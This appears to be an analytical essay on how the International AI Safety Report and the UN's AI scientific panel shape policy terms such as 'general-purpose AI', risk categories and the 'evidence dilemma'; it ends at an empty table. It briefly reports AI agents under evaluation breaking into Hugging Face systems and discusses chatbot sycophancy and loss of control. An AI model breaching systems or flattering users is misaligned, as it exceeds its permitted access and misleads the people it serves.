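# How international AI assessments shape the words and frames of AI policy

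## The assessments, and what it means to influence ideas

An international scientific assessment of AI is a report in which an appointed group of experts reviews research for governments without recommending policies. Two such efforts stand out. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts and was set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

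These assessments give governments a vocabulary as well as findings, such as test scores and estimates of how many people use AI. An assessment has to name the technology, sort its dangers into kinds and describe the position policymakers are in, and officials can keep using that wording long after the test scores are out of date. Three pieces of wording in the Safety Report are worth tracing into policy: the term "general-purpose AI", the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. It is fairly easy to find out whether governments repeat this wording, but much harder to establish whether it has changed how they think. Social scientists have worked on that kind of question since the 1970s.

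### The Safety Report

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which Britain commissioned. The interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts and came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Two shorter updates came out before the next edition; the *Second key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) is dated 25 November 2025. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026), about two weeks before a summit in India.

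More than 30 people, most of them from universities and research institutes, wrote the 2026 edition. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers took up comments "where appropriate" and kept full discretion over the text, so governments could comment on the draft but not veto any of it. The British state is still closely involved. Staff of its AI Security Institute share the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the Crown owns the copyright.

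The report's scope has narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as the more dramatic dangers. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. A US Department of Commerce official sat on the advisory panel in 2025, but the 2026 edition does not name the United States among the countries backing it.

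### The UN Panel

In September 2024, UN member states decided to create a scientific panel as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. The Assembly asked them for one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see a need, and excluded military AI from their remit.

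Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Two Americans serve on the panel, but the same article reported that a US representative complained that the selection was not transparent and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence.

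The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They had about three months to write. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and presents its report as a baseline for a wider consultation with outside experts. The Safety Report's drafts, by contrast, go through outside reviewers before publication. The UN Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting that the Panel exists to inform. The Panel plans its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

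The UN Panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel stressed that its findings need no UN review or approval.

### What remains when recommendations are off the table

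Both groups work under nearly the same restriction. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the General Assembly asked the UN Panel for work that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Policy advice would make it harder to meet both needs. States that regulate AI in very different ways can all accept a survey of the evidence, but they would probably not all accept the same policy recommendations. The restriction also suits the experts, who disagree among themselves. No member of the UN Panel has to endorse every point in its report.

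A group that is not allowed to give policy advice still has to define its subject. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as "AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks". A program that only scores loan applications falls outside that definition, however much harm it does. If officials use the definition in a law about general-purpose AI, that law will exclude such programs too.

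Classification can steer a reader in a similar way. The Safety Report puts loss of control under "malfunctions", next to unreliable answers, which makes it look like a fault for engineers to fix. The UN Panel's September brief suggested that keeping AI safe might now be a question of "collective security" as well as corporate governance. Collective security is the UN's own term for threats that states must answer together, so a diplomat who accepts the sentence has partly decided who is responsible for the problem, even though the sentence contains no recommendation. Omissions also matter. A ministry that took its list of AI risks from the 2026 Safety Report would miss copyright disputes and biased systems, which the 2025 edition included and which are still problems.

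The third way to influence ideas is by describing the situation policymakers face. Calling it a dilemma about timing presents timing as the consideration to worry about, even if the assessment leaves the choice open.

The assessments do not always separate description from advice. The UN Panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, states and scientists "one promising option", and writes that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with softer instruments such as voluntary commitments. Both statements are mild advice, though not labelled as such. Guterres was free to be blunter. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, as UN News (2026) reported.

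### Three ways of using research

In the 1970s, governments were funding more and more research, but scholars who studied its effects found that very little of it was used in decisions. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) traces the debate that followed. The early studies had looked for *instrumental use*, in which an official applies a finding directly to a particular decision. *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) describes the process this assumes, in which a single decision-maker starts with a question, searches for information, weighs it and applies it. An AI regulator would fit this description if she read that models can often tell when they are being tested and rewrote her testing rules in response.

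In a 1977 article, the American social scientist Carol Weiss argued that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in Conaway). In this *conceptual use*, research changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular decision. Weiss also called it the "enlightenment" function of research. This is the kind of influence that definitions and classifications are most likely to have.

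Weiss's remaining category is the use of research "to support a predetermined position". She called this political use; many later writers call it *symbolic use*. A minister who promises an AI safety institute and then has a speechwriter find a supporting line in the Safety Report is using the report symbolically. Dividing use into three categories is a simplification. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) listed seven meanings, and *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Academies, 2012) still noted confusion over what "use" means. But three categories are enough to distinguish the cases that matter for AI policy.

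Conceptual use is slow. From 1980, Weiss wrote about "knowledge creep", in which new ideas "seep into people's consciousness" and gradually alter how they frame issues and design the alternatives. In 1993 she offered an experienced scholar's guess rather than a measurement: "Perhaps it takes 5 or 10 years or more" before decision-makers respond to an accumulation of consistent evidence. Five to ten years from the interim report of May 2024 is 2029 to 2034. If Weiss was even roughly right, most of the Safety Report's conceptual influence still lies ahead at the end of 2026. In that case, wording that has already spread through official documents has either spread much faster than she would have expected or has not yet changed much thinking.

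The timescale may be shorter in AI policy. Ministers have met at an AI summit roughly once a year, and each full edition of the Safety Report has come out shortly before one. But Weiss had in mind evidence that accumulates and keeps supporting the same conclusion, and evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. By the time it appeared in January, Bengio had to add a note about o3, a new OpenAI model whose early results far exceeded previous scores on several of the hardest tests. If individual findings go out of date that fast, the terms and categories may be most of what accumulates from one edition to the next.

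### Daviter's criticism: the missing organisations

Weiss admitted in 1986 that knowledge creep was largely a descriptive metaphor. Daviter, a political scientist at the University of Potsdam, mainly complains that the model does little to explain how ideas seep into policy and neglects the organisations in which officials work. He argues that a government department works with only part of any complex problem. Its remit determines what its staff look for and which criteria they apply, and they tend to dismiss information that does not fit. An independent central bank, for example, watches inflation and a few other indicators, and gives less weight to the rest. Contrary evidence can therefore build up outside such an organisation for years without seeping in.

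Daviter argues that rivalry between departments brings research into policymaking. When two departments both claim a problem, each has a reason to cite research that supports its claim. In one of his examples, research that links homelessness to mental illness can help move responsibility from financial assistance programmes to public health agencies, provided that the two are separate organisations. If a single administration runs both, its officials can disregard the finding more easily. When authority over an issue changes hands, the new owner brings a new understanding of the problem. Daviter calls this abrupt change a "knowledge shift".

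Daviter therefore expects conflicting ideas to have their largest effects where authority is in dispute, which is nearly the opposite of what Weiss expected. She thought that research was most likely to inform officials' thinking where it "disturbs few social arrangements and institutional interests". AI seems to fit Daviter's description, since ministries for technology, labour, justice and security can all claim authority over part of it, and any of them could use a category such as "systemic risk" to argue for more. On his account, a frame might go unused for a long time and then become official doctrine within months of a reorganisation. His article is theoretical, however, and he offers these conditions tentatively, without testing them against a set of cases.

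### Using a word, accepting a frame, deciding differently

Claims about the influence of an assessment often run together three things that need different evidence.

The least demanding kind of influence is the use of a word. UN India's *AI explained*, a short guide for the public, tells readers that governments face "what experts describe as an 'evidence dilemma'". The phrase has plainly spread, but this isn't evidence that any official in India or elsewhere sees the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence differently.

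Accepting a frame means adopting its definition of what a problem includes and what kind of answer it needs. The General Assembly's resolution refers to artificial intelligence without singling out any type. Yet the UN Panel made foundation models (large, broadly trained models on which others build applications) and general-purpose AI the main topic of its first report, arguing that such systems "introduce different governance challenges" from AI built for a single task. Its members had accepted the idea behind the term "general-purpose AI", that systems with a broad range of abilities pose a separate problem.

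An assessment can also lead a government to decide differently. Suppose a government had planned to collect several years of accident data before requiring AI companies to report incidents. Its officials read the argument about the evidence dilemma, conclude that the data would come too late, and bring the requirement forward. To call this influence on a decision, one would have to show that the officials would have waited without the argument. That proof has to come from internal papers or the officials themselves, because a published law seldom records what its drafters would otherwise have done.

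Any of these can occur without the others. Guterres's "do not wait" sounds like one side of the evidence dilemma, but he introduced it with "The science is here". The UN Panel, by contrast, had written that policymakers must decide now "with insufficient scientific grounding" or risk being too late. Perhaps he meant only that the evidence of danger is strong enough to act on. Even so, he urged early action from a different premise and without using the phrase "evidence dilemma".

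If a policy document repeats an assessment's wording, the obvious explanation is that the document's drafters read the assessment, but there are others.

Both texts may draw on a common source. Bengio and colleagues explain their focus by pointing to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. It singled out risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse and problems of control. A government that pairs misuse with loss of control in 2026 may simply be repeating what it signed before the first assessment existed.

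The same people may also have contributed to both texts. Besides Bengio, at least four of the UN Panel's 40 members worked on the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer in 2025, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee to the advisory panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who was the UN's nominee in 2025, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. The Safety Report's advisory panel also included serving officials, such as Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. As a reviewer, such an official can suggest a ministry's preferred wording to the experts, and that wording can then appear in the published assessment with scientific authority.

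A citation can show where an idea came from without showing that it persuaded anyone. The UN Panel's governance chapter cites the 2026 Safety Report when it describes the evidence dilemma, but Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chaired the Panel's work. The citation therefore doesn't show whether the other members found the argument convincing or just let a co-chair's familiar phrase stand. Use of the argument by people who had no part in either assessment would be better evidence of influence, especially if they cited it and then did something they had not planned to do.

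## General-purpose AI: where the term came from and what it includes

The term "general-purpose AI" entered draft European law two and a half years before the Safety Report first used it. Lawmakers had already spent years arguing about what it should cover when Bengio's experts borrowed it. Readers could easily assume the experts coined the term, because the Safety Report defines it early and uses it constantly.

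### A law built around purposes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly according to what each system was for. Makers of software that ranks job applicants would have heavy duties, while makers of spam filters would have almost none. This works when the maker has a purpose in mind, but a company that sells access to a large language model can't know whether its customers will use it to write advertising or screen job applicants. The draft therefore didn't make clear how to classify the model's risk. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the effort to bring such models into the law with "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

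Governments first tried to close the gap in November 2021. Slovenia was then chairing the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. Its compromise text introduced a category of "general purpose AI systems", which were "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or translating. France, which took over the chair in 2022, added that people could use them "in a plurality of contexts".

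*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argued that this wording made it hard to tell general-purpose systems from the rest. For example, an image-recognition program may do only one task, yet hospitals, farms and car makers can all use it. Whether it counts as general-purpose depends on whether you count tasks or settings. The EU included image recognition in its list of examples, so the new category could have included many of the single-task programs it was supposed to exclude.

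The lawmakers had no standard definition to adopt, because few people had used the term before the AI Act, and those who did applied it to anything from hypothetical machines with human-level abilities to a program that simulates medical treatments. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, reported in 2022 that the scientific literature had no common definition. Its 2023 review of 28 academic and policy definitions also found no convergence, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Many of the definitions conflated general-purpose systems, foundation models and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content).

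*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compares four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose: how many distinct tasks it can do, how well it does them, how readily it adapts to new ones, and whether it shows abilities nobody trained it to have. These tests can give conflicting results, because one system might do hundreds of tasks badly while another does three very well and picks up a fourth with little extra training.

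OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the Slovenian text, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The question became more urgent, but the terminology remained unsettled. In March 2023 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) used the heading "General-purpose AI (foundation models)" in its account of the draft, as if the two were the same thing. Three months later the Parliament adopted a position that defined a foundation model as a broadly trained model that others could adapt, and a general-purpose AI system as one that people could use for many things its makers had not specifically designed it for.

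### What the Act finally said

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, merged the two ideas and has no separate category for foundation models. Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition mentions models trained on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

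The phrase "self-supervision at scale" also appears in the definition of "foundation model" that Stanford University researchers published in 2021. The EU dropped the term but kept part of its definition under a different name.

Article 3(66) then defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The model is the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4, and the system is the product built around it, such as the ChatGPT app. The legal definition relies heavily on this distinction, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act never defines "AI model".

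Article 51 adds a second, stricter level for models with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A model can fall well below this threshold and still be general-purpose, though people sometimes treat the threshold as the definition of general-purpose AI. It only affects whether the Act classes a model as carrying "systemic risk", a phrase that has a different meaning in the Safety Report.

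The two levels resemble a proposal that The Future Society made in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* in September 2023, while the negotiations were still going on. It recommended sorting general-purpose AI into tiers by risk, with different requirements for each. The Future Society had found that nobody agreed on the category's boundaries. Tiers would make those boundaries matter less, since a model just inside the category would have only light duties.

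### How the term reached the Safety Report

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 was about "frontier AI". The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, defined this as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could "perform a wide variety of tasks" and were at least as good as the most advanced models of the day. The Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and the EU endorsed, used nearly the same words and also mentioned foundation models. The summit's vocabulary therefore already included "general-purpose AI", as part of the definition of "frontier AI".

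Six months later, the UK government's interim report was about general-purpose AI, although its title used the term "Advanced AI". The term "frontier AI" now appeared in the glossary, with the definition used at Bletchley.

According to the introduction, the report covers only general-purpose AI because this kind of AI had made the fastest progress, its risks had been studied less, and the writers had little time. These are reasons to leave out narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones. The introduction, the Chair's note and the glossary don't explain why the writers said "general-purpose AI" rather than "frontier AI". In his note, Bengio wrote that he was confident the restriction had been right, but that the variety of AI makes it hard to define "any subgroup of AI cleanly". In the first full edition, he again cited the technology's rapid progress and its less-studied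 risks.

There are two plausible explanations for the choice, though the evidence for them is only circumstantial. First, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* described "frontier AI" as "the government's chosen definition", and an assessment with advisers from 30 countries had some reason to avoid its host's term. Second, the EU, which nominated one of the advisers, was about to write "general-purpose AI" into law. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, four days after the interim report came out.

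The change of name altered the report's subject less than one might expect. The interim report's stated focus was general-purpose systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which were then among the strongest available. That is close to what the summit had called frontier AI. The clearest difference is that the Bletchley Declaration had included narrow AI systems if their capabilities were dangerous enough, whereas the interim report left out all narrow AI and used evidence about it only where it helped to explain general-purpose AI.

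The Safety Report did not introduce the term, but it's hard to say exactly where its writers got it. The term first became a legal one in the EU, and Schwab and colleagues credit the EU Act with the whole regulatory concept. But the Safety Report's definition is closer to the British one. Both say "perform a wide variety of tasks", while the Act says "a wide range of distinct tasks" and adds several conditions. The simplest explanation is that the term passed from the Brussels negotiations to the Safety Report through Bletchley, though the report's writers would also have known the EU text directly.

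There is better evidence that the Safety Report helped spread the term. In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues contrast general-purpose AI with AI that is "specialised for one specific function or domain". Six months later, Schwab and colleagues drew up a definition for comparing laws in twenty jurisdictions. They said they based it on the EU Act, The Future Society's reviews and earlier international texts, but it contains the same phrase in American spelling. Evidently, people who trace the concept to European law can still use the Safety Report's words to explain it.

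### The definitions side by side

The official texts agree on the central idea and differ at the edges.

| Text | What counts as general-purpose | Further limit on the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Safety Report, 2024 | A model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that someone can adapt to do so; a system built on such a model, or on a specialised model derived from one | Focus on AI at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra |
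| Safety Report, 2026 | Models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain | Focus on "the most capable" systems, with no number |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | A model with significant generality that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and fits into various products | Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 training operations |
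| EU AI Act, Article 3(66) | A system based on such a model that can itself serve a variety of purposes | None for systems |
| UN Panel, 2026 | "Foundation models and general-purpose AI", able to perform a wide variety of tasks or to adapt to them | None in the definition |

Suppose a firm retrains a large language model to answer only questions about Portuguese tax. Under the interim report's definition, the product is general-purpose AI because it is derived from a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(66), it probably isn't a general-purpose system, since it serves one purpose, although the underlying model still counts as general-purpose and its developer still has duties. Both results are sensible, because a risk assessment needs to cover the flaws that a model passes on to whatever people build with it, while a law needs to specify each company's duties. It would be odd to hold the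 tax firm responsible for the model's ability to write computer viruses if its product can't do so.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less need to be exact. It puts foundation models next to general-purpose AI without saying how the two differ, and uses both terms to draw a contrast with "task-specific" AI. The panel says task-specific AI brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution can deploy the system deliberately.

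The UN Panel also writes that people increasingly regard AI as a "general-purpose technology", like electricity or the steam engine. Economists use this phrase for a technology that spreads widely through an economy, even if each machine that uses it does only one job, as most electrical appliances do. A reader who confuses this with "general-purpose AI" could take a claim about the economic importance of AI in general as a claim about chatbots.

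General-purpose AI is also different from "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The interim report warned against confusing the two and described general-purpose AI as "a much weaker concept". A model that can write poems, summarise contracts and translate Swahili can be general-purpose even if it does all three badly.

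### What the rival terms direct attention to

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that terms and definitions can affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced. The competing names for advanced AI illustrate this, because what a regulator has to find out depends on which name they start from.

The Stanford researchers used "foundation model" for models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The term compares the model to a building's foundation, where a defect affects everything on top. This draws regulators' attention to the training data, the developer's tests and the many companies that depend on one supplier. The term indicates little about how powerful a model is, and it is a better fit for models that others build on than for finished products that people use directly.

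A model counts as "frontier AI" if it matches the best models of its day, so a regulator has to compare models with each other and monitor the few leading companies. A model can also leave the category without becoming any less dangerous. GPT-4 Turbo helped define the frontier in May 2024, but would have stopped counting once much better models appeared. Dropping older models makes sense if the main worry is new and untested capabilities, but less sense if the worry is what millions of people might do with an older model.

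The G7 used another term in its Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments agreed in 2023. It covered "the most advanced AI systems" and gave the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems as examples. Schwab and colleagues describe this as the first multilateral agreement to define its scope by capability, whereas earlier ones, such as the G20's principles of 2019, had covered AI systems in general. "Advanced" is also a ranking, but it applies to systems rather than models, and there is no threshold at which a system becomes advanced. A company can sign a voluntary code without knowing the threshold, but it would want to know it if it faced a fine.

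The term "general-purpose AI" draws a regulator's attention to the range of things a model can do. It highlights the difficulty that no one can list all the uses in advance, so somebody has to examine the model itself before the uses are known.

These categories overlap heavily, and one law can combine them. In California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the number in the EU Act. The California law uses "foundation model" where the EU Act uses "general-purpose AI model". The 2026 Safety Report defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model designed for adaptation to many later tasks, and says that frontier AI can be thought of as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The interim report that preceded it had defined foundation models without mentioning general-purpose AI. The Safety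 Report now treats general-purpose AI as the broader category that includes the other two, which neither the Stanford researchers nor California's legislators had done.

### Is AlphaFold 3 general-purpose?

The definitions classify ChatGPT the same way, but AlphaFold 3 is a harder case. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced the model in May 2024. It predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA and other molecules, and how they fit together, but it can't hold a conversation or write code.

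The Safety Report nevertheless counts it as general-purpose AI. The interim report listed it within days of the announcement, explaining that AI is general enough if it can do many tasks inside one field, "like structural biology". Bengio and colleagues list it again in 2026, with other biological models such as Evo 2, and argue that people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. A model trained to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact, find the places where a drug molecule might bind, and design small ring-shaped proteins called cyclic peptides.

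The argument is reasonable, but it does not fit easily with the 2026 definition, which excludes AI that specialises in "one specific function or domain". Structural biology looks very much like one domain. The interim wording avoided this problem by explicitly allowing that a single domain could be enough.

AlphaFold 3 meets two of the conditions in the EU definition because it is an AI model and laboratories can build it into various drug-discovery tools. It learned largely from molecular structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory, which isn't the self-supervised training that the Act describes. This doesn't disqualify it, because the Act mentions self-supervised training only as an example.

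That leaves "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks", and whether AlphaFold 3 meets them depends on how one counts tasks. A biologist would count working out a protein's shape and finding where a drug binds to it as separate tasks, because they have separate uses. But both involve predicting where the atoms go, so a lawyer comparing AlphaFold 3 with a model that can draft a will, explain a joke and debug software would see them as versions of one task. The second reading seems closer to what the legislators had in mind, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support it. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. AlphaFold 3 does none of those things. The rule is only indicative, but a developer would need a good reason to expect a different result.

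AlphaFold 3 is general-purpose AI in the Safety Report but probably not in EU law. The broader definition is useful in the Safety Report because the report covers whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and models trained on biological data are relevant to that question even if they can't chat. But if an official in Brussels assumes that the report's findings on general-purpose AI are about the same models that the Act's general-purpose rules cover, she will overestimate how much of the biological risk those rules address.

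### Is a broad term a good idea?

During the EU negotiations, more than 75 organisations and experts endorsed a policy brief, described in Ken on Threats' *Five Considerations To Guide the Regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, which argued that the category had to be expansive and cover a range of technologies if the Act was to be "future proof". This argument has some force because the Slovenian text came before ChatGPT, and a category written around the best-known products of 2021 might have missed ChatGPT, which made the subject urgent. Britain's 2023 discussion paper similarly said that future frontier systems might not be based on language models.

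The other strong reason for a broad category is that some decisions happen only once, when a developer trains the model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate them, but the images can then appear wherever the model is available. A regulator who looked only at individual applications would keep finding the same problem in different applications. The broad term helps here because it covers a model regardless of what anyone intends to do with it.

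*Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* reports on a roundtable where people from companies, nongovernmental organisations and government agencies generally agreed that the definition in the EU proposal was too broad and vague. They warned that it could criminalise AI development and weaken protection against abuses. The final Act is more precise about models than the draft they discussed, but "significant generality" still cannot be measured precisely, as the AlphaFold 3 example shows.

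A more basic problem is that breadth is a poor guide to danger. A small chatbot that a student trains cheaply may handle a very wide range of tasks and have no worrying abilities, while a specialised biological model may handle a narrow range and have some very worrying ones. This may be why few official texts use the broad term on its own. The EU adds a threshold based on the number of operations used in training, and the Safety Report concentrates on the most capable systems. Regulators use the broad category to determine whom they may question, and a second test to determine how rigorously to question them.

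The second test also has weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computing power while a model is in use. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ more in capability than they once did. If training computation becomes a less informative measure, regulators will have to rely more on judging capabilities directly, which is harder than counting operations.

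The term also puts the AI it leaves out at a disadvantage. The interim report acknowledged that narrow AI can lead to biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice. It had sensible reasons to leave narrow AI out, and never suggested that these problems were unimportant. But a government that organises its AI policy around general-purpose AI will tend to fund institutes, tests and specialists for language models. The EU partly avoided this by adding general-purpose models to a law that already covered systems with specific purposes. A country that started from the Safety Report alone would need other sources on narrow AI.

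Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* makes a different criticism. It argues that if a law treats risk as a property of models, regulators will rely on technical compliance and neglect the institutions and social conditions that determine whether harm occurs. For example, a hospital that checks an AI system's advice and one that doesn't can get very different results from the same model. This is a fair objection to relying on model tests alone, but a less convincing one to having a general-purpose AI category, because the developer can inspect the training data and repair the model, while the hospital can't.

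## Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks: how the three-way division works

Having settled on general-purpose AI as their subject, the Safety Report's writers had to put its dangers in some order. Every edition has used the same three headings. *Malicious use* is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. *Malfunctions* are cases where AI fails, or acts against the intentions of its users or developers. *Systemic risks* result from the wide deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, and they can arise even if every system works as intended. (EU law gives "systemic risk" another meaning.)

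### The sorting rule

A harm that somebody intended counts as malicious use. An unintended harm counts as a malfunction if an AI system failed or did something its makers and users didn't want, and as systemic otherwise. The Safety Report never sets out the test in this form, but Bengio and colleagues describe the headings as a way to analyse "different mechanisms of harm", and the test reproduces most of their choices.

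Many cases are easy to classify. A fraudster who clones a manager's voice to make an employee transfer money is using AI maliciously. The UK government's interim report gives an example of a malfunction. After OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored around the top 10% in a simulated bar exam, some lawyers began to use it in their work and faced severe professional consequences for errors such as inaccurate citations. If thousands of companies stop hiring junior copywriters because AI writes well enough, the harm is systemic, because neither malicious use nor a malfunction caused it.

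Privacy is harder to classify. The International AI Safety Report listed it under systemic risks in 2025, but one of the problems it describes there is a model leaking personal details from its training data, which sounds like a malfunction. Another is criminals using AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people, which is plainly malicious use. Neither problem depends much on how widely society has adopted AI.

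Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, fits the three-way division even less neatly. The 2026 Safety Report discusses it under malicious use, in a section on manipulation, although the same section notes that some of these harms are unintended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes sycophancy in terms that fit all three headings, calling it "a systemic risk" and then, in the same paragraph, an "alignment and security failure" that adversaries can exploit.

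Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Some overlap does little harm in a table of contents, but it would matter more if a government used the headings to divide responsibilities among ministries.

### Where the headings came from

The interim report introduced the division in May 2024 without naming a source for it. The most likely precursor is *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that analysts already tended to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that this missed the ways in which technology changes the situation people are in, which they called "structure". Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. Nobody had misused the railways and the trains ran as designed, but interlocking timetables meant that countries had to mobilise quickly and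 completely or not at all. On one reading of the history, this helped to bring about the war and widen it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division closely resembles the Safety Report's. They mentioned job losses, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy as harms AI could cause without any accident or obvious misuse. All three appear among the interim report's systemic risks.

But Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structure as a "perspective" to apply to every risk, including those that look like accidents. They discussed a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they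 were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. On this view, AI changes people's incentives, which in turn affect how they build it.

The interim report separated these two halves, calling AI's effects on society "systemic risks" and listing the pressures on developers, such as the incentive to release products quickly, as "cross-cutting risk factors". Its systemic risks do not include the 2019 article's most developed example, that AI might make nuclear deterrence less stable.

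The British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit is closer to the interim report's three-way division. It grouped the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and had a separate section on "cross-cutting risk factors", a phrase the interim report also used six months later. British officials also ran the interim report's secretariat. The interim report's scheme differs only in renaming societal harms and widening "loss of control" into a category that also includes bias and ordinary unreliability.

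The label "malicious use" may have come from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which used it as the first of four headings, alongside AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote that paper, also helped write the interim report, which thanks his co-author Dan Hendrycks in its acknowledgements. However, the phrase was common by then, so these connections are only suggestive.

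Three people connected with the idea of structural risk worked on later editions. Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked for his input, joined the writing group for 2025. Dafoe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, as did Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws directly on the 2019 article. None of the three is among the interim report's named contributors, so these links can't explain the original choice of headings. By 2024, many people who worked on AI risk were familiar with the idea of a third category, and the writers could have picked it up without consulting the article.

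### From thirteen risks to eight

The headings have stayed the same, but the risks under them have not.

| Heading | Interim report, 2024 | First full edition, 2025 | Second full edition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
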